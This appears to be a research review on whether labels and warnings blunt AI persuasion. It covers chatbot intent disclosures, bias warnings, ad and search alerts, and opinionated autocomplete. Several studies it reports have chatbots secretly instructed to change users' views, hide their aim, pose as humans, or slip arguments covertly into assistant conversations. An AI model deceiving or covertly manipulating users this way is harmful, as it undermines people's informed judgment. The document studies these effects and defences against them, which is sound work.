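Gallegos and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write one persuasive message on each of four policies, then corrected the factual errors by hand. According to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), one message argued against geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and another against drug imports. The other two argued for paying college athletes and for holding social media platforms liable for users' posts. The researchers chose topics on which few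 people have firm views, so that the messages could persuade people and the AI label would have some influence to reduce.

Each participant read one message with an AI label, a human-expert label or no label. The AI label attributed the message to an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". On average, the messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale.

| Comparison | Difference in attitude shift (points) | 95% interval |
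|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human-expert label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label, without people who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
| AI label against human-expert label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Even at the favourable end of the first interval, the AI label would have removed only about 18% of the average shift. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

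Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The last row, which leaves out the disbelievers, comes closest to showing an effect, but leaving them out makes the groups less comparable. The researchers dropped 57 people who doubted the human-expert label and 29 who doubted the AI label. If the doubters were harder to persuade, dropping more of them from the human-expert group would make that label look more persuasive than it was.

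Older participants reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human-expert label (−3.13 points, interval −5.80 to −0.46). Age was the only one of five characteristics that made a significant difference. Because the comparison was with a human-expert label, this result does not show that an AI label protects older people better than no label.

The word "expert" may also have raised the AI's standing enough to offset any distrust of machines. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer or more sceptical label might have a different effect.

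### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The source might matter more in a conversation, because people respond to a partner as well as to a text. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues recruited 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief in a two-round chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert".

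Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. The result was the same when the chatbot wrote in a more human style. In their comments afterwards, 45% of those in the "expert" group clearly described the source as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out people who had detected the AI did not change the result.

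*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found a large difference. The 554 participants had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some were told that they would debate the theory with an AI. Others were told that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, although the same AI model wrote the replies. A control group chatted about the fire service.

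Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 12.9 under the human labels, while it rose by 0.8 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the drops were 7.88 and 13.76 points, so the AI label removed 43% of the influence (1 − 7.88/13.76). Here the label made people less likely to give up a false belief, although the researchers had expected them to be more open to an AI.

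Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was real, but had no reason to exclude similar people from the AI group. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general. The researchers also had the AI rewrite its replies in both groups to sound human. This made the replies less polite, which may have seemed odd to people who had been told they were talking to an AI.

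People rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for 3.86 points of the 5.88-point gap between the two groups. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner more favorably as a result.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters more to people personally and because the public has become warier of chatbots. They did not vary either factor, so both explanations are untested. Both experiments also compared an AI label with a suggestion or claim that the partner was human, so they are better evidence about revealing that a supposed person is a bot than about labelling text that had no stated author.

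### Lower accuracy ratings without a clear change in opinion

A label can make people doubt a text without changing their view of its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work. The page looked like BBC News. For half the participants, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

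| Outcome | Effect of the label | As a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (5-point scale) | −0.163 | −4.1% |
| Interest in the policy (4-point scale) | −0.096 | −3.2% |
| Support for the policy (5-point scale) | −0.022 (not significant) | −0.6% |
| Concern about online misinformation (5-point scale) | −0.014 (not significant) | −0.4% |

These estimates are unusually useful because this survey company invited people at randomly chosen addresses across Great Britain, whereas most studies of AI labels recruit volunteers from online panels. Based on the reported figures, the label's effect on support was between a fall of about 0.11 points and a rise of about 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

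It is harder to tell how much of the article's influence the label removed, because Wang and colleagues asked about support only after people had read the article, and every group read one. If the article persuaded nobody, the label had no influence to remove. The experiment therefore shows that a drop in perceived accuracy need not lower support, but not that a persuasive article would have kept its full effect with the label.

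Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, including its use by news organisations. The explanation made the label less damaging, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Many participants knew little about the technology in mid-2024, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. If they are right, the label may also lower perceived accuracy less as people become more familiar with AI.

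Gallegos and colleagues may have found no drop in perceived accuracy because their participants came from Prolific, an online research panel whose members know AI-generated text relatively well, and because their label described the AI as an expert.

### Readers who miss the label

At least some readers in both of these experiments took in the label, but many in a German experiment did not. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a note directly below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it.

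Only 41.5% of the people who saw the note later said that the text had mentioned a source, and 135 of 383 (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or an AI. The note had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the text or on whether they intended to follow its advice.

As in the nudge experiments, inattention can hide a real effect. If people who overlook a label react as though it were absent, then:

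measured effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice

If a label removes 30% of an AI's influence on people who notice the label, and 35% of people notice it, the average reduction is 10.5%. Researchers would need about eight times as many participants to detect this reduction as they would if everyone noticed the label.

The note could therefore have had a real effect in the German data. On a 7-point scale, average trustworthiness was 5.21 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (interval −0.01 to 0.28). If the whole difference came from the 35% who named the AI, trust fell by about 0.4 standard deviations among them, or by as much as 0.8 at the upper end of the interval. These figures would be too high if some people read the note but then forgot it, which may have happened.

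Comparing people who noticed the note with people who missed it does not solve the problem, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Those who noticed it were less willing to pass the information on (3.34 against 3.83 on a 7-point scale). But people who were shown no note averaged 3.61, and a note can hardly make people who overlook it more willing to share. People with more education and nutrition knowledge were more likely to identify the AI, and they may also be more selective about what they share.

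Labels also tend to disappear when people retell what they have read. König and colleagues asked participants to draft a WhatsApp message to a friend about the text. Of the 569 people who wrote one, only 17 mentioned AI, although about half of all participants had seen the note.

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label later said that an AI had written the message, so inattention to the label cannot explain every null result.

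### Sales calls and the option of hanging up

The largest effect of telling people that the source is an AI comes from a field experiment on sales calls. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*), and the calls were about renewing a loan (NewNeuroMarketing, *Are chatbots catching up to human salesmen*).

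In an experiment with sales calls offering customers a renewal, chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Every customer received a call, so the experiment does not show how many would have renewed without one. If hardly any would have, the disclosure removed around 80% of the call's influence.

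Surprise is one likely reason for the difference from the survey experiments. A customer who hears a natural voice on the phone probably expects a person, whereas a survey participant has no particular expectation about who wrote a paragraph. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers who had experience with AI, which fits this explanation.

Customers could also hang up. The disclosure made calls substantially shorter, which left the chatbot less time to persuade. Sales still fell after the researchers accounted for hang-ups, so hang-ups alone do not explain the loss. Customers who kept talking to a disclosed chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing the chatbot's identity later in the call reduced sales less, presumably because customers had already heard the offer.

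Survey experiments largely miss this route, because they pay people to read to the end. A simple formula shows what they leave out:

total influence = share who stay × shift among those who stay

Suppose 80% of residents finish a conversation with the bus-lane chatbot, and their support rises by 12 points while everyone else's stays the same. The average rise is 9.6 points. If only 60% finish when the chatbot has an identity label, and their support still rises by 12 points, the average rise is 7.2 points. The label has reduced the total influence by a quarter, but a survey that kept everyone to the end would find no effect. The lower interest that Wang and colleagues measured could reduce influence in the same way if it led people to read less about a policy.

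However, knowing that they are dealing with an AI does not always make people more likely to leave. In the conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues, more participants dropped out when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5%) than when they knew they were talking to an AI (42.7%).

The effect of disclosure also depends on what people are asked to do. Moving a slider by a few points is easy, but a borrower has to trust the seller enough to accept a loan, and refusing is easier. Still, people don't resist an AI just because they are buying something. In the e-book experiment, people knew they were using a chatbot, and its persuasion still more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book.

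A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants also suggests that the sales result is unusual. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and actual behaviour, although AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do.

Disclosure caused a much smaller drop in a later field experiment than in the loan calls. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. They were also more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*.

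People may have become used to automated calls between the two experiments, but the calls also had different purposes. A driver who hangs up on a dispatcher may lose paid work, but a lender's customer loses only an offer. Responding to a call is also a much smaller commitment than renewing a loan.

The platform could partly offset the effect of disclosure by making the chatbot sound more human. Adding interjections and filler words lengthened conversations by 24.9% and made drivers 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order. Xu and colleagues found that the added words still improved results when the chatbot disclosed its identity. A company that has to reveal that its caller is a machine can therefore comply and still win back some of the lost responses.

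### Why the label often changes so little

People may already assume they are dealing with an AI, in which case the label gives them no new information. This is plausible for chatbots, and it fits the near-zero effect of the banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It is less plausible for written messages. In the unlabelled group studied by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label raised the share who thought an AI had written it to 94.6%, so it changed the beliefs of about 64% of readers about the author.

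If the label affected only those readers, its average effect on them would be larger than the average for the whole group. The largest reduction in the interval, 1.73 points, would become 2.7 points (1.73/0.64), or about 28% of the average shift. Prior knowledge could therefore have hidden a modest effect in this experiment, but probably not a large one.

A second explanation is that labeling a source as AI, unlike disclosing its intent, doesn't tell readers in which direction to correct. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that telling people a chatbot is politically biased makes it less persuasive. But readers who see only the label may make their own assumptions about the bias, as participants in the COVID-19 experiment perhaps did when they rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

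Readers may also judge arguments on their merits, whoever wrote them. The messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues relied on evidence and reasoning, which readers can assess without knowing the author. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

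On this view, a label should matter more when people have to take the source's word for something, such as the bus-lane chatbot's claim that the lane would save ten minutes. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on AI-generated images lower belief in what the images seem to show. The same reasoning may explain this, because a photograph is good evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it.

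The COVID-19 experiment is the hardest to reconcile with this account, because the same AI model argued in the same way under both labels but was much less persuasive when people were told it was an AI. The participants may have taken more of its claims on trust than readers of a short policy message do. Researchers could test the account by randomly varying both the label and the message, giving some people reasons they can check and others bare assertions. If the account is right, the label should reduce the influence of the assertions more than that of the reasons.

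## Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Unlike an identity label, an intent disclosure shows readers which way the AI is trying to influence them. In July 2026, a week before the European rule on chatbots took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this helps.

Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no notice, an identity label, or the same label plus a disclosure of the chatbot's intent. Each person rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with the chatbot for two to six rounds, then rated it again.

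The intent disclosure was much longer than an ordinary label. A card before the chat read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and stated that it had instructions to hide its aim. Underneath, people could read some of those instructions word for word, along with a sentence about the facts, data and expert opinions to expect. A one-line version stayed on screen during the chat.

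The intent disclosure halved the rise in support, from 12.6 points to 6.3, while the identity label made practically no difference. Adjusted for people's starting views, the reduction was 6.77 points. The interval, 4.36 to 9.19, runs from about a third to three quarters of the chatbot's influence. The estimates showed a reduction on all 60 policies, but the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely.

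The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98–99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it.

### Arguing back

People who read the intent disclosure were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They scored 0.71 points higher than the label group on a 7-point scale of persuasion knowledge. They also scored 0.49 points higher on counterarguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this by asking whether people had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, argued against it in their heads or thought of contrary information.

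The chat logs fit these answers. Among people who saw the intent disclosure, 15.5% wrote at least one phrase of open disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice and 7.5% of those who saw the label. The disclosure group also wrote slightly more messages on average (3.4, compared with 3.0 without a notice), so they did not resist by leaving early.

They felt more manipulated and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. This counts against reactance as the main explanation, because people who resent a threat to their freedom should be angry about it.

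*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people received the same kind of AI-written replies from either a supposed human or an acknowledged AI. People argued less with the AI and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. If this is common, telling people that they are talking to an AI could slightly increase its influence, and telling them what it is trying to do may reduce its influence partly by giving them a reason to argue.

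The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people about counterarguing after they had given their final view of the policy, so those who kept their old opinion may have remembered arguing more than they did. The persuasion-knowledge questions also overlap with the notice, because someone who has just read that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion will naturally agree that it was trying to.

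### Which part of the notice worked?

The design cannot show which part of the treatment caused the reduction, because everyone in the third group received all of it. The reduction could come from learning the position, seeing the actual instructions, or discovering that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. It could also come from the banner, which reminded people of the warning while they read each argument.

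Learning the chatbot's position may have mattered less than it seems. The researchers described the conversation to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even people who didn't get the intent disclosure had a strong clue about which side the chatbot would take. The disclosure added emphasis and detail, and it made plain that the chatbot would try to change the reader's own mind.

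Researchers could separate the effects of these parts by randomly assigning people to different notices. One group would read only that the chatbot wants to persuade them, a second would also learn the position, and a third would learn both the position and the concealment. Each group would need several hundred people, because the differences in effect between partial notices are likely to be smaller than the difference between a full notice and none.

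### Why a general warning did as well as a specific one

Orchinik and Rand tried a simpler warning in two American experiments with 3,208 people in total. Their general warning mentioned that people can prompt language models to persuade, but not that anyone had done so with the chatbot in the experiment.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The final score combined four attitude questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive a $100 donation. The general warning reduced this score by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.74 to 2.89).

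In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from xAI. Some saw only the general warning. Others were also told in a sentence after it whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree with the question. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, which just missed statistical significance, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.50 points, which just reached it.

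With both experiments pooled, the warnings removed 48.1% of the AI's influence (interval 36.8% to 59.5%), although the reduction in raw points was only about a quarter of the average shift without a warning. An invented example shows how both figures can come from the same data.

Suppose 2,000 people discuss housing and 200 discuss gun sales. Without a warning, views on housing move by 4 points and views on gun sales by 12. A warning halves both shifts, to 2 and 6. If researchers weight the reductions by the number of people, the average reduction is 2.4 points ((2,000 × 2 + 200 × 6) ÷ 2,200). The unweighted average of the original shifts is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a reduction of 30%, although the warning removed half of the influence on each topic.

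Something similar probably happened here. The estimate from the housing experiment was about three times as precise as those from the second experiment, so it would dominate an average of raw points. The shift without a warning also varied greatly between topics, judging by its interval of 0.50 to 16.34 points. It is therefore reasonable to say that the warning removed about half of the shift. However, the percentage is unstable when the original shift is close to zero, because a tiny change in points is then a large percentage change.

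People need to know the direction of a bias to correct for it, so it is surprising that naming the direction added so little. Perhaps this is because the chatbot's own messages revealed it, as the messages in Wood and Quinn's older studies probably did. The chatbot had to argue for one side over at least three exchanges, so a person who had read the general warning could soon tell which side that was.

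People may also have taken the general warning about AI manipulation as a hint about the chat that followed, because researchers showed it immediately beforehand. Someone who saw the same warning above every chat, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, would have less reason to think it applied to any particular one.

The experiment also did not measure the difference between the two warnings very precisely. The observed difference was 0.27 points, and the reported test implies an interval of roughly 3 points on either side. The specific warning could therefore be nearly twice as effective as the general one, or noticeably less effective.

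In the second experiment, people who saw a warning were more likely to drop out (10.3% with the general warning and 11.6% with the specific one, compared with 7.9% with no warning). If the most irritated people left, the remaining groups would be less comparable, but the result barely changed when Orchinik and Rand excluded the group that saw the specific warning.

Neither warning seems to have made people much more suspicious of AI in general. Trust in generative AI was 0.83 points out of 100 lower than in the unwarned group, which was not a significant difference, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 2.35 points. People apparently became more careful in one conversation without losing much trust in the technology. That would be useful in a warning that millions of people see, provided it also helps them tell good arguments from bad ones.

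### A warning can also block accurate information

That last condition is doubtful. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view, with instructions to change the participants' minds without deceiving them.

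Before the three-round chat, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these warnings was fairly mild, while the stronger one added facts about donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

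| Notice | Average fall in the false belief (0–4 scale) | Share of the correction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Mild warning of bias against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% (interval 9–35%) |
| Strong warning of bias against the reader's party | 0.86 | 28% (interval 16–40%) |

Both party warnings weakened the correction significantly more than the even-handed notice about AI bias did. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning works as well as a specific one, perhaps because theirs raised the possibility that someone had prompted the AI to manipulate people. The even-handed notice instead mentioned imperfections that designers were trying to fix, which is almost reassuring. A general notice may need to mention a motive before it makes people resist.

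The strong warning also made large changes of mind less common. Among people who had firmly held the false belief, 34.4% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strong warning. The warned group wrote and argued more, as people given the intent disclosure did in Britain, but here most economists would say the belief they defended was wrong.

The alleged bias also depended on the reader's party. Democrats read that the model's training data leaned right, and Republicans read that it leaned left. But the chatbot was instructed to argue for the economists' view with everyone. If people had corrected only for the bias they had read about, a Republican who supported rent control should still have listened to an argument against it, since opposing rent control is not a typical left-wing position. The warnings' effect persisted whether or not the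 false belief fitted the person's own party. People seem to have resisted the chatbot in general, without checking whether its argument matched the alleged bias.

Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warnings, the strong party warning slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations. It also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations.

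People cannot reliably tell true arguments from false ones without help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued either for the theory or against it. The truth had no consistent advantage, and people rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy.

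A warning that makes people resist everything would have helped half of those participants and harmed the others. It is also unclear whether resistance helped people in the British study. An automated check rated 95.7% of the 12,681 factual claims made by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot as accurate. The chatbot could still have misled people by leaving things out, so some resistance was reasonable.

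### Popups about adverts that match your personality

A notice can also disclose how a message was matched to its reader. In microtargeting, advertisers use personal data to choose a message for a particular kind of person. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three British studies of popups that disclosed microtargeting, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

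The researchers picked people who scored especially high or low on the personality trait openness to experience and showed them 15 real political adverts from Facebook. Ten adverts matched the participant's personality and five did not. A popup covered five of the matching adverts until the participant closed it. In the two later studies, participants read in the popup that the advert "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of microtargeting. They then rated how persuasive each advert was on a 5-point scale.

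| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching adverts | Drop with a popup | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 (not significant) | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 (not significant) | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popups had no meaningful effect, because all three drops passed an equivalence test. But they used a default software setting that put the test's bounds at 0.126 points in either direction. The advantage of matching was 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a loss of more than half of it could have counted as negligible. On a rough average of the three studies, the popups removed about a quarter of the advantage. They clearly left most of it in place, but the results don't justify saying they did nothing.

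The design may also have hidden part of the effect. Everyone in the two later studies read about microtargeting in the instructions, so the studies compared people who had only this general warning with the same people when a specific advert was pointed out to them. If the general warning made them warier of every advert, the studies could not detect it.

Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may even have read the popup as confirmation that the content suited them. Online shops use phrases like "chosen for you", which convey much the same information, to sell things.

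Teaching people to spot targeting is easier than making them resist it. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) asked British women to fill in a short questionnaire about how extraverted they were and gave them their score. These women then correctly judged 90% of the time whether beauty adverts targeted their personality, compared with 64% for women who had filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Merely describing extraversion did not help. The researchers did not measure whether the women who recognised the targeting found the adverts less persuasive.

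### Alerts about slanted search results

Alerts worked much better against biased search rankings. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) built a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about the 2015 British election, half favouring David Cameron and half favouring Ed Miliband. For some people, the engine put all the pages favouring one candidate first. For others, it alternated between pages favouring each candidate.

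The researchers asked people which candidate they would vote for before and after they searched. Without a warning, the number choosing the candidate at the top of the search rankings grew by 39.0%. It grew by 22.1% when a banner warned that the results favoured that candidate, and by 13.8% when a mark beside each result also showed whom it favoured. The banner alone removed 43% of the influence, and the banner and marks together removed 65%.

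The detailed alert let people see where the results began to favour the other candidate, and they clicked more on those lower results. The banner alone did not significantly change which results people clicked, so they probably discounted what they read at the top. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely, so a rule about the order of results would protect people better than a notice about it.

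Noticing the bias did not protect people who saw no alert. Among people who saw slanted rankings without an alert, those who later complained of bias had moved much further towards the favoured candidate than the rest (67.9% against 36.8%). The reason is unclear, since those who complained were also more likely to click on lower-ranked results, which favoured the other candidate. Among people who saw the banner, those who mentioned bias moved somewhat less than those who did not.

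Most participants were Americans choosing a British prime minister, so they had little at stake, and they knew little about Miliband in particular. The influence of rankings may also depend on the setting. In a preregistered experiment on five debated topics, Timmermans and co-authors found that attitudes changed about equally whether the rankings were strongly biased or not. The ranked results were balanced overall, as in the mock election. An alert can't reduce the influence of rankings much if they have little influence to begin with.

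### Why some notices work better than others

| Notice | What influenced people | Outcome | Share of influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent disclosure (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | A chatbot's arguments for a policy | Attitude | 50% |
| General and specific warnings (Orchinik and Rand) | A chatbot's arguments, usually against the person's view | Attitude, plus a donation in one study | 48% |
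| Warnings of party bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | A chatbot's correction of a false belief | Belief | 23–28% |
| Microtargeting popups (Carrella and colleagues) | An advert's match with personality | Rated persuasiveness | About 25% of the extra persuasiveness |
| Search alerts (Epstein and colleagues) | The order of search results | Voting intention | 43–65% |

These percentages measure different things. The popup's percentage is the reduction in the extra persuasiveness that comes from matching, so even at 100% the advert would still be as persuasive as an unmatched one. The intent disclosure's percentage is the reduction in the chatbot's entire influence.

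The studies also measured different outcomes. Carrella and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advert was, but someone can admire a clever advert without changing her vote. A popup might make her less willing to act on the advert without changing her rating of it. Carrella and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings predict real effects, but they also say that popups might reduce clicks or sharing even where ratings stay the same.

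Whether a warning works probably depends most on the kind of influence. A warned person can argue back against a chatbot, or scroll down to find the side that a search engine ranks low. An advert in a style that suits her gives her nothing comparable to dispute or look up. Warnings have also failed against slanted AI writing suggestions, which again influence people through wording rather than open argument.

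This account is incomplete. The shopping chatbot in the e-book experiment made arguments, and customers knew it would promote some books, yet labels and a warning reduced its influence by only an estimated 17%. But customers who haven't read any of the books have few arguments of their own, and most people in that experiment cared little about the result.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If telling people about persuasion weakens it, a company might persuade them more effectively by hiding it. The best evidence comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly gave some voters a version with secret instructions to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income.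 It could do so only when the subject fitted the conversation naturally, and at most once in each relevant session.

After eight weeks of this, people's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for. Another group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that directly challenged their view. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert approach moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the direct conversation by 21.

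"Overt" here describes how the chatbot argued, not whether people had read a notice about its instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that openness makes an AI more persuasive. The two approaches also exposed people to very different amounts of persuasion. In the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The average participant had only two or three such conversations in eight weeks.

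Some participants never encountered the topic, but that does not explain the whole gap. If all of the covert effect came from the 60% who did encounter it, their attitudes moved by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), which is only a sixth of the effect of one direct conversation. The assistant raised the subject only briefly, which could explain the rest. The researchers also measured the direct conversation's effect immediately, while the effect of the covert remarks had weeks to fade.

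An earlier test on the same platform supports this reading, because covert persuasion worked fairly well there when people spent time on the subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly favoured social media in some of the conversations. The attitudes of people in those conversations moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

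A clean test of disclosure would give everyone the same assistant with the same covert instructions and tell a random half about the instructions. Velez and colleagues did not include a group that was told, but their result bears on where a warning would be useful. If persuasion requires a sustained conversation about the subject, a warning would be useful in that conversation. Warning people about an assistant that mentions basic income in passing twice in two months would do little, because those mentions would hardly influence them.

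### From the experiment to ordinary use

Outside an experiment, people can ignore a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their card on screen for at least ten seconds, yet only 79.1% of people who saw the intent disclosure later recalled it. If the notice affected only the people who recalled it, it reduced their shift by 8.57 points. In the German study of nutrition texts, just 35% correctly named the AI source. If the same share took in the notice, it would reduce the average shift by 3 points, or less than a quarter of the chatbot's influence.

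A notice may also become less effective with repetition, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose participants saw it once, acknowledge. Someone who sees the same warning every morning will probably stop reading it, much as people stop reading cookie banners. People might also forget the warning before they forget the arguments, and all three chatbot experiments measured attitudes too soon after the conversation to show how long the protection from a single notice lasts.

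Some of the measured reduction may be due to experimental demand, where participants give the answers they think researchers want. A person who reads that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion, and then sees the opinion question again, can easily guess that the study is about resisting persuasion. She may leave the slider where it was to show that she isn't easily swayed. The open disagreement in the chats suggests that people did more than adjust their final answers, although they could have been performing there too. Participants would find it harder to fake a choice with real consequences some weeks later.

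The notices in these experiments also came from researchers, who had no reason to soften them, but a campaign does. People who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so an honest campaign loses goodwill as well as influence. Riverside Buses might prefer to write "This assistant helps residents learn about the bus lane", which is true but leaves out the assistant's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit, and some proposed laws would require operators to make them.

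A false or selective notice can do harm even when nobody hides anything about the chatbot. The warnings of party bias contained real facts, chosen to suit each reader's suspicions, and they made people keep mistaken beliefs. A politician who wanted supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot could use the same method.

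## AI suggestions in people's own writing and decisions

Warnings can halve a chatbot's influence, probably because people who know its purpose can argue back. Autocomplete gives them much less to argue with. Suppose a resident is writing to the council about a bus lane, and her email program suggests ways to finish her sentences. She types "The bus lane would" and sees "help patients reach the hospital on time" in grey. If she accepts the suggestion, the words become part of her letter. If she ignores it, she has still thought about patients. Either way, she agrees with the letter she has written.

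The model of advice-taking described earlier doesn't fit this case well, because it treats advice as separate from a person's own view. A suggestion that arrives while someone is still forming a view can change that view, leaving no separate advice to discount.

### How suggestions change what people write and think

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that a writing assistant can shift people's opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, about a second and a half after they stopped typing. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

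People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and an assistant critical of social media moved them by 0.19.

Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect on people's posts. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The assistant had more effect on the posts of people who finished quickly, but it also affected those of people who took four to six minutes.

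Few people noticed that the suggestions were slanted. When the assistant took the side they already favoured, 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it took the other side.

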